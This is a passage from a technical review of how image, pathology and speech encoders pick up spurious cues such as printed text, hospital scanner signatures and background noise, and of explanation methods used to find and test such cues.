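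They trace the focus on people to cropping. SimCLR and Barlow Twins create their altered copies partly by cropping images at random, and training rewards features that appear in both copies. If each crop is half as wide as the photo and starts at a random position, every crop includes the middle of the photo. A point one tenth of the way in from the edge is in one crop out of five, so it is in both crops only once in 25 times. A person in the middle is therefore a much more reliable cue for matching the two copies than a logo in the corner.

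This mechanism is plausible and would explain why SimCLR responds mainly to people and not to logos. It also depends on the data, because cropping can favour people in the centre only if photographers tend to put them there. Retraining SimCLR with different crops would show how much each factor contributes.

Concern about such effects predates this work. Kauffmann and colleagues cite two papers from 2021, *Intriguing properties of contrastive losses* and *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, and a later paper on feature suppression. Feature suppression occurs when a few easy features are enough to satisfy the training objective, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn others.

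Comparing CLIP with SimCLR can't separate the effect of the training objective from that of the data, because CLIP learned from images with captions and SimCLR from images alone. Matching images to captions rewards any information that appears in both. If a photograph shows "ACME" on a truck and the caption also contains "ACME", reading the word is an easy way to find the right caption. Reading would help much less if captions never repeated the words in their images.

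In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) checked how often captions repeat text that appears in their images. They used LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web. About 55 percent of the images contained text, and in 61 percent of those, the caption repeated at least one of the words exactly.

Painting over the text in these images lowered the average similarity between image and caption in OpenAI's CLIP from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over random areas of similar shape lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the fall came from losing the text rather than from damage to the picture.

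The training experiments are a more direct test because they kept the objective fixed and changed the data. Each model learned from three million image-caption pairs and was then tested on recognising ImageNet objects without further training. A model trained on images containing text that the captions did not repeat reached 19.3 percent accuracy, close to the 20.4 percent for randomly chosen pairs. A model trained on captions consisting entirely of words visible in the images reached only 1.2 percent. Text in the images had little effect by itself, and the large drop came from captions that repeated it.

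Lin and colleagues also trained a larger model on about 100 million pairs from which they had removed images with detectable text. To measure its tendency to read, they showed it pictures of single words on a blank background and computed the similarity between each picture and the word:

| Model | Training pairs | Similarity of a printed word to itself | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
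| Trained without text in images | 100 million | 0.163 | 52.6 |
| DataComp medium, unfiltered | 128 million | 0.268 | 17.6 |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 400 million | 0.317 | 63.3 |
| OpenCLIP, trained on LAION-2B | 2 billion | 0.368 | 66.6 |

Similarities from different models are not strictly comparable, since one model may give higher values to everything. But the text-free model scored lowest by a wide margin, and the model trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size scored much higher. These results don't support the idea that CLIP's use of text comes mainly from its objective, which rewards reading text in an image only when the caption repeats it.

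The data and the models also influence each other. The creators of LAION-2B used OpenAI's CLIP to discard image-caption pairs with low similarity, which favoured images containing text that matched their captions. OpenCLIP was then trained on the remaining pairs and became the best model in the table at reading text in images.

Filtering out text can make a model worse at tasks that depend on text. In a related experiment with BLIP, another model for images and language, training without text in images slightly improved answers to ordinary questions about pictures. But when the model had to match a caption to an image containing text that the caption referred to, the success rate fell from 56 to 32 percent.

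### Text in current CLIP encoders

Text written on an image can still mislead newer CLIP models. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model classifies a picture of a cat with the word "Goose" written across it as a goose.

In *Dyslexify* (2025), researchers wrote wrong labels onto photographs and trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read information out of a network's layers. At the last layer, the probes identified the written label with more than 99 percent accuracy for every CLIP model tested. A probe shows that information is present in a layer, but not that the model's output depends on it.

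Liu and colleagues tested that dependence by intervening. A transformer's attention layers consist of parallel units called heads, each of which gathers information from different parts of the image. The researchers broke down each head's output into simpler features and looked at which images activated each feature. Some features responded to images of similar objects, while others responded to images that shared only similar printed words. The heads dominated by this second kind of feature were probably the ones that processed the printed text.

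They then shifted those heads' attention away from the image patches. Across five CLIP models and four sets of images with misleading text, accuracy improved by up to 46.9 percent, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by no more than about 1 percent. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because weakening the suspected heads changed the classifications in the expected direction.

Liu and colleagues attribute CLIP's ability to both read text and recognize objects to its training objective of matching images with captions. Their experiments show where a trained model processes text, but they did not vary the objective or the captions, so the results do not establish why the model learned to read.

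The flaw can also affect models that answer questions about images, since LLaVA, Qwen-VL and InternVL have used CLIP's image encoders. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that a similar intervention in the encoder made such models more accurate on images with misleading text.

### Hospital signatures in pathology encoders

Pathology is better suited to comparing training data, because most of its encoders learn with similar objectives. These encoders turn small patches of a microscope slide into embeddings, and laboratories use them to detect cancer or predict how a tumour will respond to treatment. Hospitals cut, stain and scan tissue differently, which leaves a signature unrelated to the disease.

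de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten encoders on 2,000 patches of tissue from five organs and five medical centres. A linear classifier trained on the embeddings from one encoder, Phikon-v2, identified the centre with 99.3 percent accuracy and the cancer type with 83 percent.

The robustness index compares the influence of cancer type and medical centre on the embeddings. Among each patch's 50 nearest neighbours, it divides the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre. If a typical patch has 30 neighbours with the same cancer type and 40 from the same centre, the index is 0.75. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. Virchow2 scored 1.2 and was the only one of the ten encoders to score above 1.

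de Jong and colleagues also traced how the signature led to wrong diagnoses. Their classifier gave each patch the most common label among its nearest neighbours, so they could identify the neighbours behind each error. With five centres, 20 percent of these neighbours should come from the patch's own centre by chance. For Phikon-v2, the closest ones came from the same centre more than 95 percent of the time. This goes further than the linear classifier, since it connects the signature to particular mistakes.

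*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong et al., 2026) confirmed the problem on a larger scale, finding deficits in all 20 encoders it tested on data from 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, the embeddings predicted the source hospital with 88 to 98 percent accuracy. In one case, a downstream model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

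The robustness index also has weaknesses. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, point out that the version used by Kömen and colleagues counts only neighbours that match the patch in either biology or hospital but not both. On Camelyon, a collection of lymph node images, more than half of the patches had no such neighbours within the chosen range, so the index excluded them. The excluded patches differed between encoders.

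Their alternative searches as far as necessary. For each patch, it finds the five nearest patches with the same biology from other hospitals, at an average distance d_bio, and the five nearest with different biology from the same hospital, at an average distance d_hosp. The margin is

(d_hosp − d_bio) / (d_hosp + d_bio)

If the distances are 0.3 and 0.2, the margin is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. A positive value means that biology has more influence than the hospital on where the patch lies. These are some of the results on Camelyon:

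| Encoder | Accuracy for tumour (%) | Accuracy for hospital (%) | Median margin | Patches with no positive margin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8 | 95.7 | 0.20 | 12.9 |
| CONCH | 97.1 | 95.4 | 0.20 | 22.5 |
| UNI2-h | 98.6 | 98.6 | 0.04 | 37.0 |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4 | 99.9 | −0.21 | 93.2 |
| Hibou-L | 97.1 | 100.0 | −0.44 | 99.3 |
| DINOv2-B, trained on everyday images | 91.9 | 91.2 | 0.05 | 34.5 |

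CONCH and Hibou-L identify tumours equally well, but CONCH has nearly the best margin and Hibou-L has the worst. A laboratory that compared them only on tumour accuracy would miss this difference. Even Virchow2 places about one patch in eight no closer to matching tissue from other hospitals than to different tissue from the same hospital.

To test whether the margin predicts harm, Grisi and colleagues trained classifiers on data with progressively stronger correlations between hospital and diagnosis. Encoders with higher margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across three collections. At hospitals absent from the training data, the rank correlations were weaker, between 0.64 and 0.85, partly because new hospitals cause other difficulties.

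Kömen and colleagues point out that self-supervised training, in which the learning signal comes from the images themselves, is designed to capture any differences in the data, including technical ones. That would explain why every encoder contains the hospital signature, but it can't explain the large differences between encoders, since most of them were trained with some version of the same method, DINO. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the Kömen study, gives a correlation of 0.692 between an encoder's robustness and the size of its training set. Larger training sets usually cover more hospitals, but they are also often used to train larger encoders, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of data.

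DINOv2-B learned from everyday images, but its embeddings still revealed which hospital a slide came from with 91.2 percent accuracy, so an encoder doesn't need to train on slides to pick up the hospital signature. Its median margin was higher than those of 11 of the 20 pathology encoders. For those 11, training on tissue improved the recognition of tumours but strengthened the hospital signature even more.

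Training on images paired with text may discourage one spurious strategy in pathology, although it encourages a different one on web images. BIFOLD reports that encoders trained on slides together with text reports were among the most robust. A likely reason is that pathologists' reports describe the tissue and rarely mention the stain, so matching images to reports rewards biological features. If so, the effect of this kind of training depends on what the text contains.

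Further training can reduce the signature. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, fine-tuned ten encoders and raised their average robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. The gains were uneven, and Phikon, one of the weakest encoders, only rose from 0.48 to 0.63. Accuracy on most other tasks also improved. Waiv, the company behind the work, released two of the resulting models.

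They also clustered Phikon-v2's embeddings of the Camelyon patches with k-means and compared the clusters with the known labels. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, was 0.46 for the hospital and 0.00 for the presence of cancer. After fine-tuning, the index was 0.01 for the hospital and 0.67 for cancer, although none of the fine-tuning data came from the five hospitals. A researcher who clustered the original embeddings to look for disease subtypes would have found groups of hospitals.

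The signature that Filiot and colleagues found in this collection seems to come mainly from the scanner rather than the hospital. Three of the five hospitals used the same model of scanner, and in a plot of the original embeddings their patches formed a single cloud. The other two hospitals had different scanners, and the patches from each formed a separate cluster.

This evidence on pathology all comes from classifiers, neighbours and clusters, not from attribution. The methods require someone to suspect that the hospital influences the representation and to know which hospital each image came from, as Grisi and colleagues acknowledge. A heatmap would probably have helped little, because stain and scanner affect the whole image. If it highlighted tissue, the reason could be the tissue's colour as easily as its structure.

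### Text and speech

There is less evidence of spurious strategies in text encoders. Opitz and colleagues suggest that similarity scores may depend mainly on superficial features such as shared words. Attributions for sentence encoders show them matching meaningless end markers with each other and neglecting negation, but researchers have not followed up these findings with the kind of test that exposed the truck logo.

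In speech, researchers have tested encoders by removing the signal that is supposed to matter. Jouaiti and Ma took recordings that other researchers use to detect medical conditions and kept only the segments without speech. They computed embeddings of these segments with wav2vec 2.0, a widely used speech encoder, and trained a classifier on them. The scores below are F1 scores, averaged over the classes according to their size:

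| Recordings | What the classifier predicts | Full recording | Non-speech only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria, a motor speech disorder | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| UCLASS | Where the recording took place | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 |

In the first three collections, the classifier did as well without speech as with it. Background noise or microphone settings could explain this, and the UCLASS result shows that the embeddings contain information about the recording site.

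The medical results are somewhat uncertain. TORGO has only 15 speakers, so a test set with a fifth of them has about three. In DAIC-WOZ, about 76 percent of participants are not depressed, so a classifier that labeled everyone "not depressed" would score about 0.66. The segments without speech could also contain real signs of illness, since dysarthria affects breathing.

Removing background noise from the silent segments lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.71 on TORGO and from 0.89 to 0.66 on UCLASS, so noise probably supplied much of the information in them. But when Jouaiti and Ma removed the noise from the full recordings, the scores did not fall (0.91 on TORGO and 0.85 on UCLASS). A classifier could therefore use the noise in silent segments but did not need it to classify the full recordings.

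## How can a strategy that nobody suspected be found across a whole dataset?

The researchers who tested pathology and speech encoders already knew what to look for, such as a hospital's signature. BiLRP revealed cues that nobody had listed beforehand, such as a truck's logo, but each explanation covers only one pair of images. A collection of 10,000 images has about 50 million pairs. At ten seconds per heatmap, a person would take 28 hours to view one for each image and about 16 years to view one for each pair. Several methods therefore summarise explanations over a whole dataset, so a person needs to look at only a few examples.

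### Clustering the heatmaps

Spectral relevance analysis, which Lapuschkin and colleagues built for classifiers, groups similar heatmaps. It handles one class at a time:

1. Compute a heatmap of the class score for each image with LRP.
2. Shrink every heatmap to the same small grid (20 by 20 cells in their study) by adding up the relevance in each cell.
3. Link each heatmap to its nearest neighbours.
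4. Use the links to estimate the number of groups, and assign each heatmap to one.
5. Look at examples from each group, especially the unusual ones.

The fourth step uses a matrix L = D − W. W has a 1 wherever two heatmaps are linked and a 0 elsewhere, and the diagonal of D gives the number of links each heatmap has. The number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of completely separate groups of heatmaps.

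Suppose six heatmaps form two groups of three, with links between all members of a group. The eigenvalues of L are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, with one zero for each group. If a single link connects the groups, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is now zero, but the jump from 0.44 to 3, called an eigengap, still suggests two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of L, which makes classes of different sizes comparable.

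The Fisher vector model's horse photographs fell into four groups. The model relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles in another, and on the copyright tag in the other two, one of upright photographs and one of wide photographs. The tag probably produced two groups because the method compares heatmaps cell by cell, and the tag fell in different cells in upright and wide photographs. A tag that could appear anywhere might not form a group. Clustering the photographs instead of the heatmaps grouped them by scene and colour and did not isolate the tag.

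The aeroplane class is a better test of discovery, because the researchers already knew about the tag. They had inspected the neural network's heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and noticed nothing wrong with aeroplanes. Spectral relevance analysis then picked out a small group of aeroplane images whose heatmaps showed relevance along the top and bottom edges. To make the photographs square, the researchers had repeated the pixels at the border, which for aeroplanes usually added plain blue strips. They tried five other ways of making the images square, including mirroring, cropping and filling the strips with random noise. All five lowered the aeroplane score, random noise the most.

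Delzer and Bender tried the method on a harder task, using the groups to label which images had a known spurious cue. They tested nine versions of image datasets and got no usable labels for four of them. In another version, most people who were not smiling had a faint watermark on their photograph, but 10 out of 500 had a bold one. The group meant to contain the bold watermarks had 30 images, and only 6 of them belonged there.

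Automatic clustering almost never worked in these tests. Delzer and Bender had to try many settings and then draw the groups by hand on plots, and they question whether someone who didn't know the cue could have done the same.

However, two of the failures Delzer and Bender report would be useful to someone searching for unknown cues. In one set of tissue images, the method grouped pictures partly covered by a black bar, all of which showed healthy tissue. In a set of celebrity portraits, it grouped people by background colour instead of gender, the cue under study. Delzer and Bender treat both as distractions and did not test whether the classifiers relied on the bar or the background, but an analyst looking for unknown cues would want to check.

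### Grouping without a class

Spectral relevance analysis needs a class both to provide the score that each heatmap explains and to determine which images to compare. Clustering the heatmaps of horses and aeroplanes together would probably just separate the horses from the aeroplanes.

For a clustering model, an analyst can explain the cluster score and examine one cluster at a time. For an anomaly detector, the analyst can explain the anomaly score and compare the items it flagged. An encoder is harder because the dot product of an embedding with a fixed copy of itself gives one heatmap per image but doesn't show which images belong together. Clustering the embeddings first would provide groups, but a strong cue, such as a scanner's signature, could define those groups. Every image in a group would then share the cue, so comparing heatmaps within the group would not expose it.

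Explaining pairs of images takes more work. With 256 patches per image, each pair has 65,536 relevances to compare, whereas a shrunken heatmap has 400. An analyst can reduce the number of pairs by explaining each image's similarity only to its ten nearest neighbours. For 10,000 images, this leaves at most 100,000 pairs, the ones that matter most for an image search. But it misses cues that push similar images apart, such as a difference in scanner between two slides of the same kind of tumour, so the analyst should also explain some distant pairs.

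### Averaging over the dataset

A simpler summary is the average heatmap. When Lapuschkin and colleagues averaged the Fisher vector model's heatmaps for horses, relevance was concentrated along the bottom and in the bottom-left corner, where the tag was. For boats, it was concentrated along the bottom, where the water was. In the neural network's average heatmaps, relevance was concentrated around the centre of the image.

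Averaging works when a cue stays in one place. Suppose a tag appears in one photograph out of five and has a relevance of 10, all in one cell of a 20 by 20 grid. The horse also has a relevance of 10 in every photograph, spread evenly over 100 cells:

| | Average relevance per cell |
|---|---|
| Horse | 0.1 |
| Tag, always in the same cell | 2 |
| Tag, equally likely to be in any cell | 0.005 |

The fixed tag stands out clearly, but the moving tag disappears, even though the model relies on it equally in both cases.

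An analyst can look for cues that cover the whole image by averaging the relevance of each frequency instead of each pixel. This would work well for the resizing noise that D2Neighbors relied on, because the noise has similar frequencies wherever it appears. It would be less useful for a small logo, whose relevance spreads over many frequencies.

Averages can also hide a cue that affects only some images. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the average relevance outside each object's bounding box with the average inside it. By this measure, the neural network depended little on the surroundings of aeroplanes, although clustering later showed that it used the blue strips in some photographs.

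### Sorting relevance by neuron

A neuron in a later layer may respond to a tag wherever it appears. Adding up relevance by neuron can therefore reveal a cue that changes position, which an average heatmap would miss. In the example above, if all of the tag's relevance passed through one neuron, that neuron's average relevance would be 2 whether or not the tag moved.

Concept relevance propagation measures what such a neuron contributes. It runs LRP from the output back to a chosen layer, keeps only the relevance of one neuron or feature map, and continues to the pixels. In the toy network from the horse example, keeping only h₁ gives 12 to the tag and 3 to the mane, and keeping only h₂ gives −2 to the tag and 4 to the mane. The two heatmaps add up to the original, which gave 10 to the tag and 7 to the mane.

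The method needs no concept labels, but it doesn't name the neurons. To work out what each neuron represents, someone has to look at the images in which it is most active or most relevant, and a large network has thousands of neurons.

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use a second model to name the neurons of the model being studied. For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most strongly, crops them to the relevant part, embeds the crops with a CLIP-type model and averages the embeddings. It then compares this average with the embeddings of words from a user-provided list. The neuron gets the closest word as its name, or no name if no word on the list fits better than an empty text.

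The unnamed neurons are the most useful for finding unsuspected strategies. Dreyer and colleagues inspected unnamed neurons relevant to the class "ox" in an ImageNet classifier. Three responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which often appeared in the dataset's pictures of oxen.

They then tested some of these cues on generated pictures without oxen. Testing each cue alone would have made the strategy look nearly harmless, because the "ox" score still separated pictures containing only a person, a palm tree or a cart from real photographs of oxen almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.98. When the pictures contained all three, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the classifier's top five guesses for more than half of them.

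In a second experiment, Dreyer and colleagues studied a classifier that separates melanoma, a skin cancer, from other skin conditions. Concept relevance propagation showed that neurons for red skin and blue plasters contributed strongly to the "other" class. The researchers removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-last layer, which they had linked to spurious cues. Adding a red tint still lowered accuracy on the non-melanoma images by over 20 percent, so although SemanticLens had identified the cue, the labelled neurons evidently did not account for all of the classifier's reliance on it. Only retraining on images with artificial versions of the cues greatly reduced this reliance.

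SemanticLens can name an encoder's neurons without class labels, but two problems are likely. Many current encoders are transformers, whose neurons Dreyer and colleagues found harder to interpret than those of older image networks. The naming model can also have its own spurious strategies. CLIP responds to printed words, so it might name a neuron after text in the example images when the neuron responds to something else.

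### Looking for directions instead of neurons

One neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and one cue may involve many neurons. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, therefore look for relevant combinations of neurons. For each neuron j in a layer, they divide its relevance Rⱼ by its activation aⱼ to get cⱼ, which measures how the output responds to that neuron. The relevance of a direction u of length one is then

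R_u = (u·a)(u·c)

In the toy network, the activations are (5, 2) and the relevances are 15 and 2, so c is (3, 1). The direction that combines both neurons equally, (1, 1)/√2, has a relevance of 14. The perpendicular direction has a relevance of 3, so the total is still 17.

The simpler of their two methods finds the directions with the highest average relevance. Ordinary principal component analysis would pick directions in which the activations are large, even if they had no effect on the output. The other method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis, splits the layer into several groups of directions, called subspaces. It searches for a split in which each subspace is highly relevant to some images and none accounts for nearly all the relevance.

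Chormai and colleagues tested this on a known artifact, a watermark in Chinese characters that an ImageNet classifier used to recognize cartons. They split one layer into four subspaces, and example heatmaps showed that one subspace clearly highlighted the watermark. The relevance of that subspace separated images in which the classifier used the watermark from the others with an AUC of 0.909, compared with 0.842 for the best of four clusters from spectral relevance analysis.

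They also added watermarks to a quarter of the test images without cartons, which lowered accuracy from about 82 to 76 percent. Subtracting the subspace's excess relevance from the carton score recovered 3.6 points. The method requires no concept labels, but a person has to recognize what each subspace represents. Because the researchers already knew about the watermark, the test doesn't show how easily someone unaware of it would have noticed it.

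An analyst applying this method to an encoder must choose carefully what to explain. If the analyst explains the dot product of an embedding with itself, each entry's relevance is its own square, so c equals a. Chormai and colleagues prove that their simpler method then reduces to a form of principal component analysis, so it would add nothing new at the embedding layer. The analyst would need to use an earlier layer or explain something else, such as the similarity to a chosen group of images.

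### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can work on embeddings directly, with no class or score to explain. It is a network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of units, only a few of which are active at once. A typical version minimises

‖a − Vz‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

where z contains the non-negative activations of the units, the columns of V are their directions, and λ is the penalty for using them.

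Suppose an encoder represents a tag as (1, 0), a mane as (0, 1) and a hurdle as (0.71, 0.71). A sparse autoencoder with one unit for each can rebuild the embedding (0.71, 0.71) from the hurdle unit alone, with a total activation of 1, or from the tag and mane units together, with a total of 1.42. The sparsity penalty rises with total activation, so it is lower for the hurdle. Interpreting the embedding as a hurdle is usually sensible, but it would be wrong for an image that contained a weak tag and a weak mane.

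The units have no names at first, but an analyst can look at the images that activate each one. Dreyer and colleagues point out that SemanticLens also works on sparse autoencoders. Liu and colleagues also broke activations down into simpler features to locate the parts of CLIP that process printed words.

Units can rebuild activations accurately and still miss what matters to the model. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, showed this with CRAFT, another concept method that aims to rebuild activations. They took images that a classifier labelled correctly and replaced the activations with CRAFT's reconstructions. Accuracy on pictures of trains fell from 100 to 40 percent. Their own method adds a penalty for changing the classifier's predictions, and its accuracy stayed at 100 percent for every class in this test.

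An encoder by itself has no predictions to preserve, so an analyst could instead check whether the rebuilt embeddings have the same nearest neighbours as the originals.

### Colouring a plot of the embeddings

A more familiar check is to plot the embeddings in two dimensions with t-SNE or UMAP and colour each point by a suspected artifact. If the colours separate, the embeddings probably contain information about the artifact. In Filiot and colleagues' plot of pathology embeddings, for example, the patches separated by scanner.

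However, an analyst can colour the points by scanner only if they already suspect the scanner and have a record of which one produced each image. Without that record, they might see three clouds and not know why the points separate. Even a clear separation doesn't show that a downstream model uses the artifact.

An analyst can notice a new cue when a plot shows small pictures instead of coloured points. Delzer and Bender made the black bar visible this way, although they plotted explanations rather than embeddings. They also found that UMAP separated groups more sharply than t-SNE but often broke a large group into pieces, which an analyst could mistake for separate strategies.

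### A search procedure

These methods have different blind spots, so an analyst who doesn't know what to look for could combine them:

1. Choose an output to explain and a set of images. This depends on the model's purpose, which also determines which cues count as spurious.
2. Decide how rare a cue can be and still matter. If a cue appears in 1 percent of images, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one example. Finding a group requires more, and Delzer and Bender's groups of about ten were reliable only for a very simple cue.
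3. Average the relevance by pixel, frequency and neuron. The analyst has to judge whether a concentration comes from an artifact or just from where photographers tend to place their subjects.
4. Cluster the explanations using several layers and settings, then look at examples from the small or unusual groups. Someone has to recognize what the examples have in common.
5. Name the neurons or sparse autoencoder units, and inspect the relevant ones that match nothing on the list. A specialist, such as a dermatologist, may need to decide whether a feature is a legitimate sign of disease.
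6. Check any suspicion against available records, such as the scanner used for each image, and colour a plot of the embeddings accordingly.
7. Remove the cue from some images, add it to others, and measure how the outputs or a downstream model's accuracy change. The analyst must judge whether the edited images are realistic and how large a loss matters. Cues that often occur together also need testing together, because each may have little effect alone, as with the palm tree, the cart and the person in the pictures without oxen.

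## How is an explanation checked against the model it describes?

Researchers can't judge whether a heatmap represents a model accurately by how sensible it looks. They can rarely compare it with the right answer, because nobody knows in advance which features a trained model uses, so they test its faithfulness indirectly. They can change the input and track the output, or change the model and check whether the explanation changes too. They can also build a model whose workings they already know and test the explanation method on it.

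### Removing the highest-ranked features

In a feature-removal test, also called pixel-flipping, the experimenter replaces features one after another, starting with those the explanation ranks as most relevant. If the output falls quickly, the top-ranked features probably matter. In the toy horse photo, setting the tag to zero lowers the classifier's output from 17 to 7, while setting the mane to zero lowers it only to 12, so an explanation that ranks the tag first does better than one that ranks the mane first.

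The test checks only the order of the features. The basic and positive-only rules of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) give the tag different amounts of relevance, but both rank it first, so the test can't distinguish between them.

The result also depends on the replacement values. If they come from a photo with a tag of 1.5 and no mane, replacing the tag lowers the output to 14.5 and replacing the mane lowers it to 12, so the mane should now rank first.

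Kauffmann and colleagues used this test on the 2019 version of their cluster explanations, with clusters of handwritten digits. They replaced each pixel with its value at the nearest point where the evidence for the cluster drops to zero. They also ranked the pixels of all digits in a single list, so a method scores better if it gives more relevance to digits that belong more firmly to their cluster.

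Their method consistently beat two simple baselines, the squared gradient and gradient times input. It did worse than integrated gradients and a method that divides the score in proportion to squared differences. Both are slower because they search for a reference point for every digit.

These two methods also had an advantage, because the test took its replacement pixels from their reference point. If the cluster score is linear between the digit and that point, integrated gradients gives each pixel exactly the amount by which replacing it lowers the score, so no other ranking can do better. The test therefore doesn't show that these two methods are more faithful in general. But it is good evidence against the two gradient baselines, because neither they nor the cluster method had this advantage.

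### Hiding parts of an encoder's input

For encoders, Crabbé and van der Schaar measured how far the embedding moved when they masked the top-ranked features. In the toy network, hiding the tag moves the embedding from (5, 2) to (1, 4), a distance of 4.5. Hiding the mane instead moves it to (4, 0), a distance of 2.2.

The experiments used an autoencoder for handwritten digits, another for heartbeat recordings, and a SimCLR encoder for small photographs. In all three, masking the first few features changed the embedding sharply, and masking more features had less additional effect. Masking features chosen by any of the attribution methods changed the embedding more than masking random ones, and integrated gradients did best each time.

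A random choice of pixels is easy to beat. If masking turns pixels in an image of a digit black, for example, a random choice will mostly fall on background that was already black, so the image will change little.

The test also measures something slightly different from what these attributions explain. It measures how far the embedding moves, while the attributions divide the embedding's dot product with a fixed copy of itself among the input features. That dot product can stay the same when the embedding moves. If hiding a feature changed the embedding from (5, 2) to (3, 7), the dot product would still be 29, but the embedding would have moved by 5.4. An attribution could correctly give that feature no relevance and score worse on the test as a result.

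### A similarity model with known answers

To test BiLRP, which explains the similarity of two inputs, Eberle and colleagues wrote a program that takes two random sequences of six digits and counts the matches between them. The correct explanation is the list of matching digits. They trained a small neural network to reproduce these counts, until its mean squared error was 0.001. They made the task harder by representing the digits with vectors that partly resembled one another.

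The score was the average cosine similarity between each method's explanation and the true matches. A baseline that multiplies the two inputs and ignores the network did not distinguish matching digits from non-matching ones. Squared second derivatives alone did no better. Hessian × Product scored much higher but wrongly assigned some negative relevance. BiLRP scored highest, with its parameter γ set to 0.09.

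Part of BiLRP's lead over Hessian × Product was guaranteed. The two methods are identical when γ is zero, so choosing the γ that best fits the true matches can't make BiLRP worse. The comparison with the other baselines is more informative, but the network had only two hidden layers below its embedding, so the result may not hold for deep encoders.

The test also assumes that if the program and the network always give the same output, they should have the same explanation. This is reasonable for counting matches, but LRP can give different explanations for models whose outputs are always the same, as with the kernel k-means networks below.

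### When removal creates unnatural inputs

Replacing pixels can produce an image unlike anything in the training data. If the output then falls, the replaced pixels may have contained an important feature, or the model may be responding unpredictably to an unfamiliar image.

This is especially awkward for anomaly detectors, which are supposed to respond to strange inputs. Suppose a kernel density model with a stiffness of 1 has stored two training points, (5, 5) and (7, 2), and scores the input (7, 5). The score is about 3.99, and nearly all of it comes from the first feature, which differs by 2 from its value in the nearest training point. Setting that feature to 5 lowers the score to about zero, as it should. Setting it to zero, a common way of removing a feature, raises the score to 25. An explanation that attributes the score to the first feature therefore passes or fails the test depending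 on which replacement value is used.

Experimenters can reduce the problem by using milder replacements, such as patches from a blurred copy of the image. They can also retrain the model on images without the top-ranked pixels, so that such images become familiar. But retraining produces a different model, which may learn to use features that the original ignored.

In *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) show how hard it is to compare removal scores between models. They trained image networks using ordinary classification with the cross-entropy loss, supervised contrastive training and triplet training. The last two methods use labels to pull the embeddings of similar images together, so these models are not unsupervised, although they learn embeddings in a related way.

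The study used two heatmap methods. Grad-CAM weights the activations in a late layer by their effect on the class score. Eigen-CAM shows the main pattern in the same activations without using the class score at all. The table gives the area under the curve as pixels disappear, where lower is better:

| | Cross-entropy | Supervised contrastive | Triplet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
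| CIFAR-10, Eigen-CAM | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| ImageNet-S50, Grad-CAM | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| ImageNet-S50, Eigen-CAM | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

Supervised contrastive training scored best throughout. On ImageNet-S50, its Grad-CAM heatmaps also changed less when the experimenters added faint noise to the images. But its heatmaps for different classes were more alike than those from cross-entropy training, and its accuracy was 85.9 percent, compared with 89.2 percent for cross-entropy.

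Arrighi and colleagues point out that the explanations of the cross-entropy networks may be no less faithful. Contrastive networks may give more reliable outputs on altered images, which would make the test itself more reliable. Comparing each heatmap with a random order of removal on the same network would help distinguish the two possibilities.

Replacing the classifier on top of the network would not change Eigen-CAM's heatmap, yet Eigen-CAM did about as well as Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10. A heatmap can therefore do well in a removal test without depending on the score it is supposed to explain, perhaps because removing the main object lowers most scores.

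### Randomising the model's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test of whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down layer by layer, and compared the heatmaps before and after. The random network no longer recognises anything, so its heatmaps should look different.

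Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same heatmap no matter how many layers were randomized. Its heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on how the experimenters compared the heatmaps. The outline of a bird was still visible in the heatmaps after they had randomised several blocks of layers, so someone looking only at the outline could have missed that the signs of the relevances had changed. But the rank correlation between the signed heatmaps fell to about zero almost immediately.

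Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), not Adebayo and colleagues, reported a failure of LRP. In *When Explanations Lie*, they found that many propagation methods, including the positive-only rule, ignore a network's later layers. Their mathematical explanation is that, under the positive-only rule, each layer mixes relevance using only non-negative shares, and repeated mixing removes the differences between starting points.

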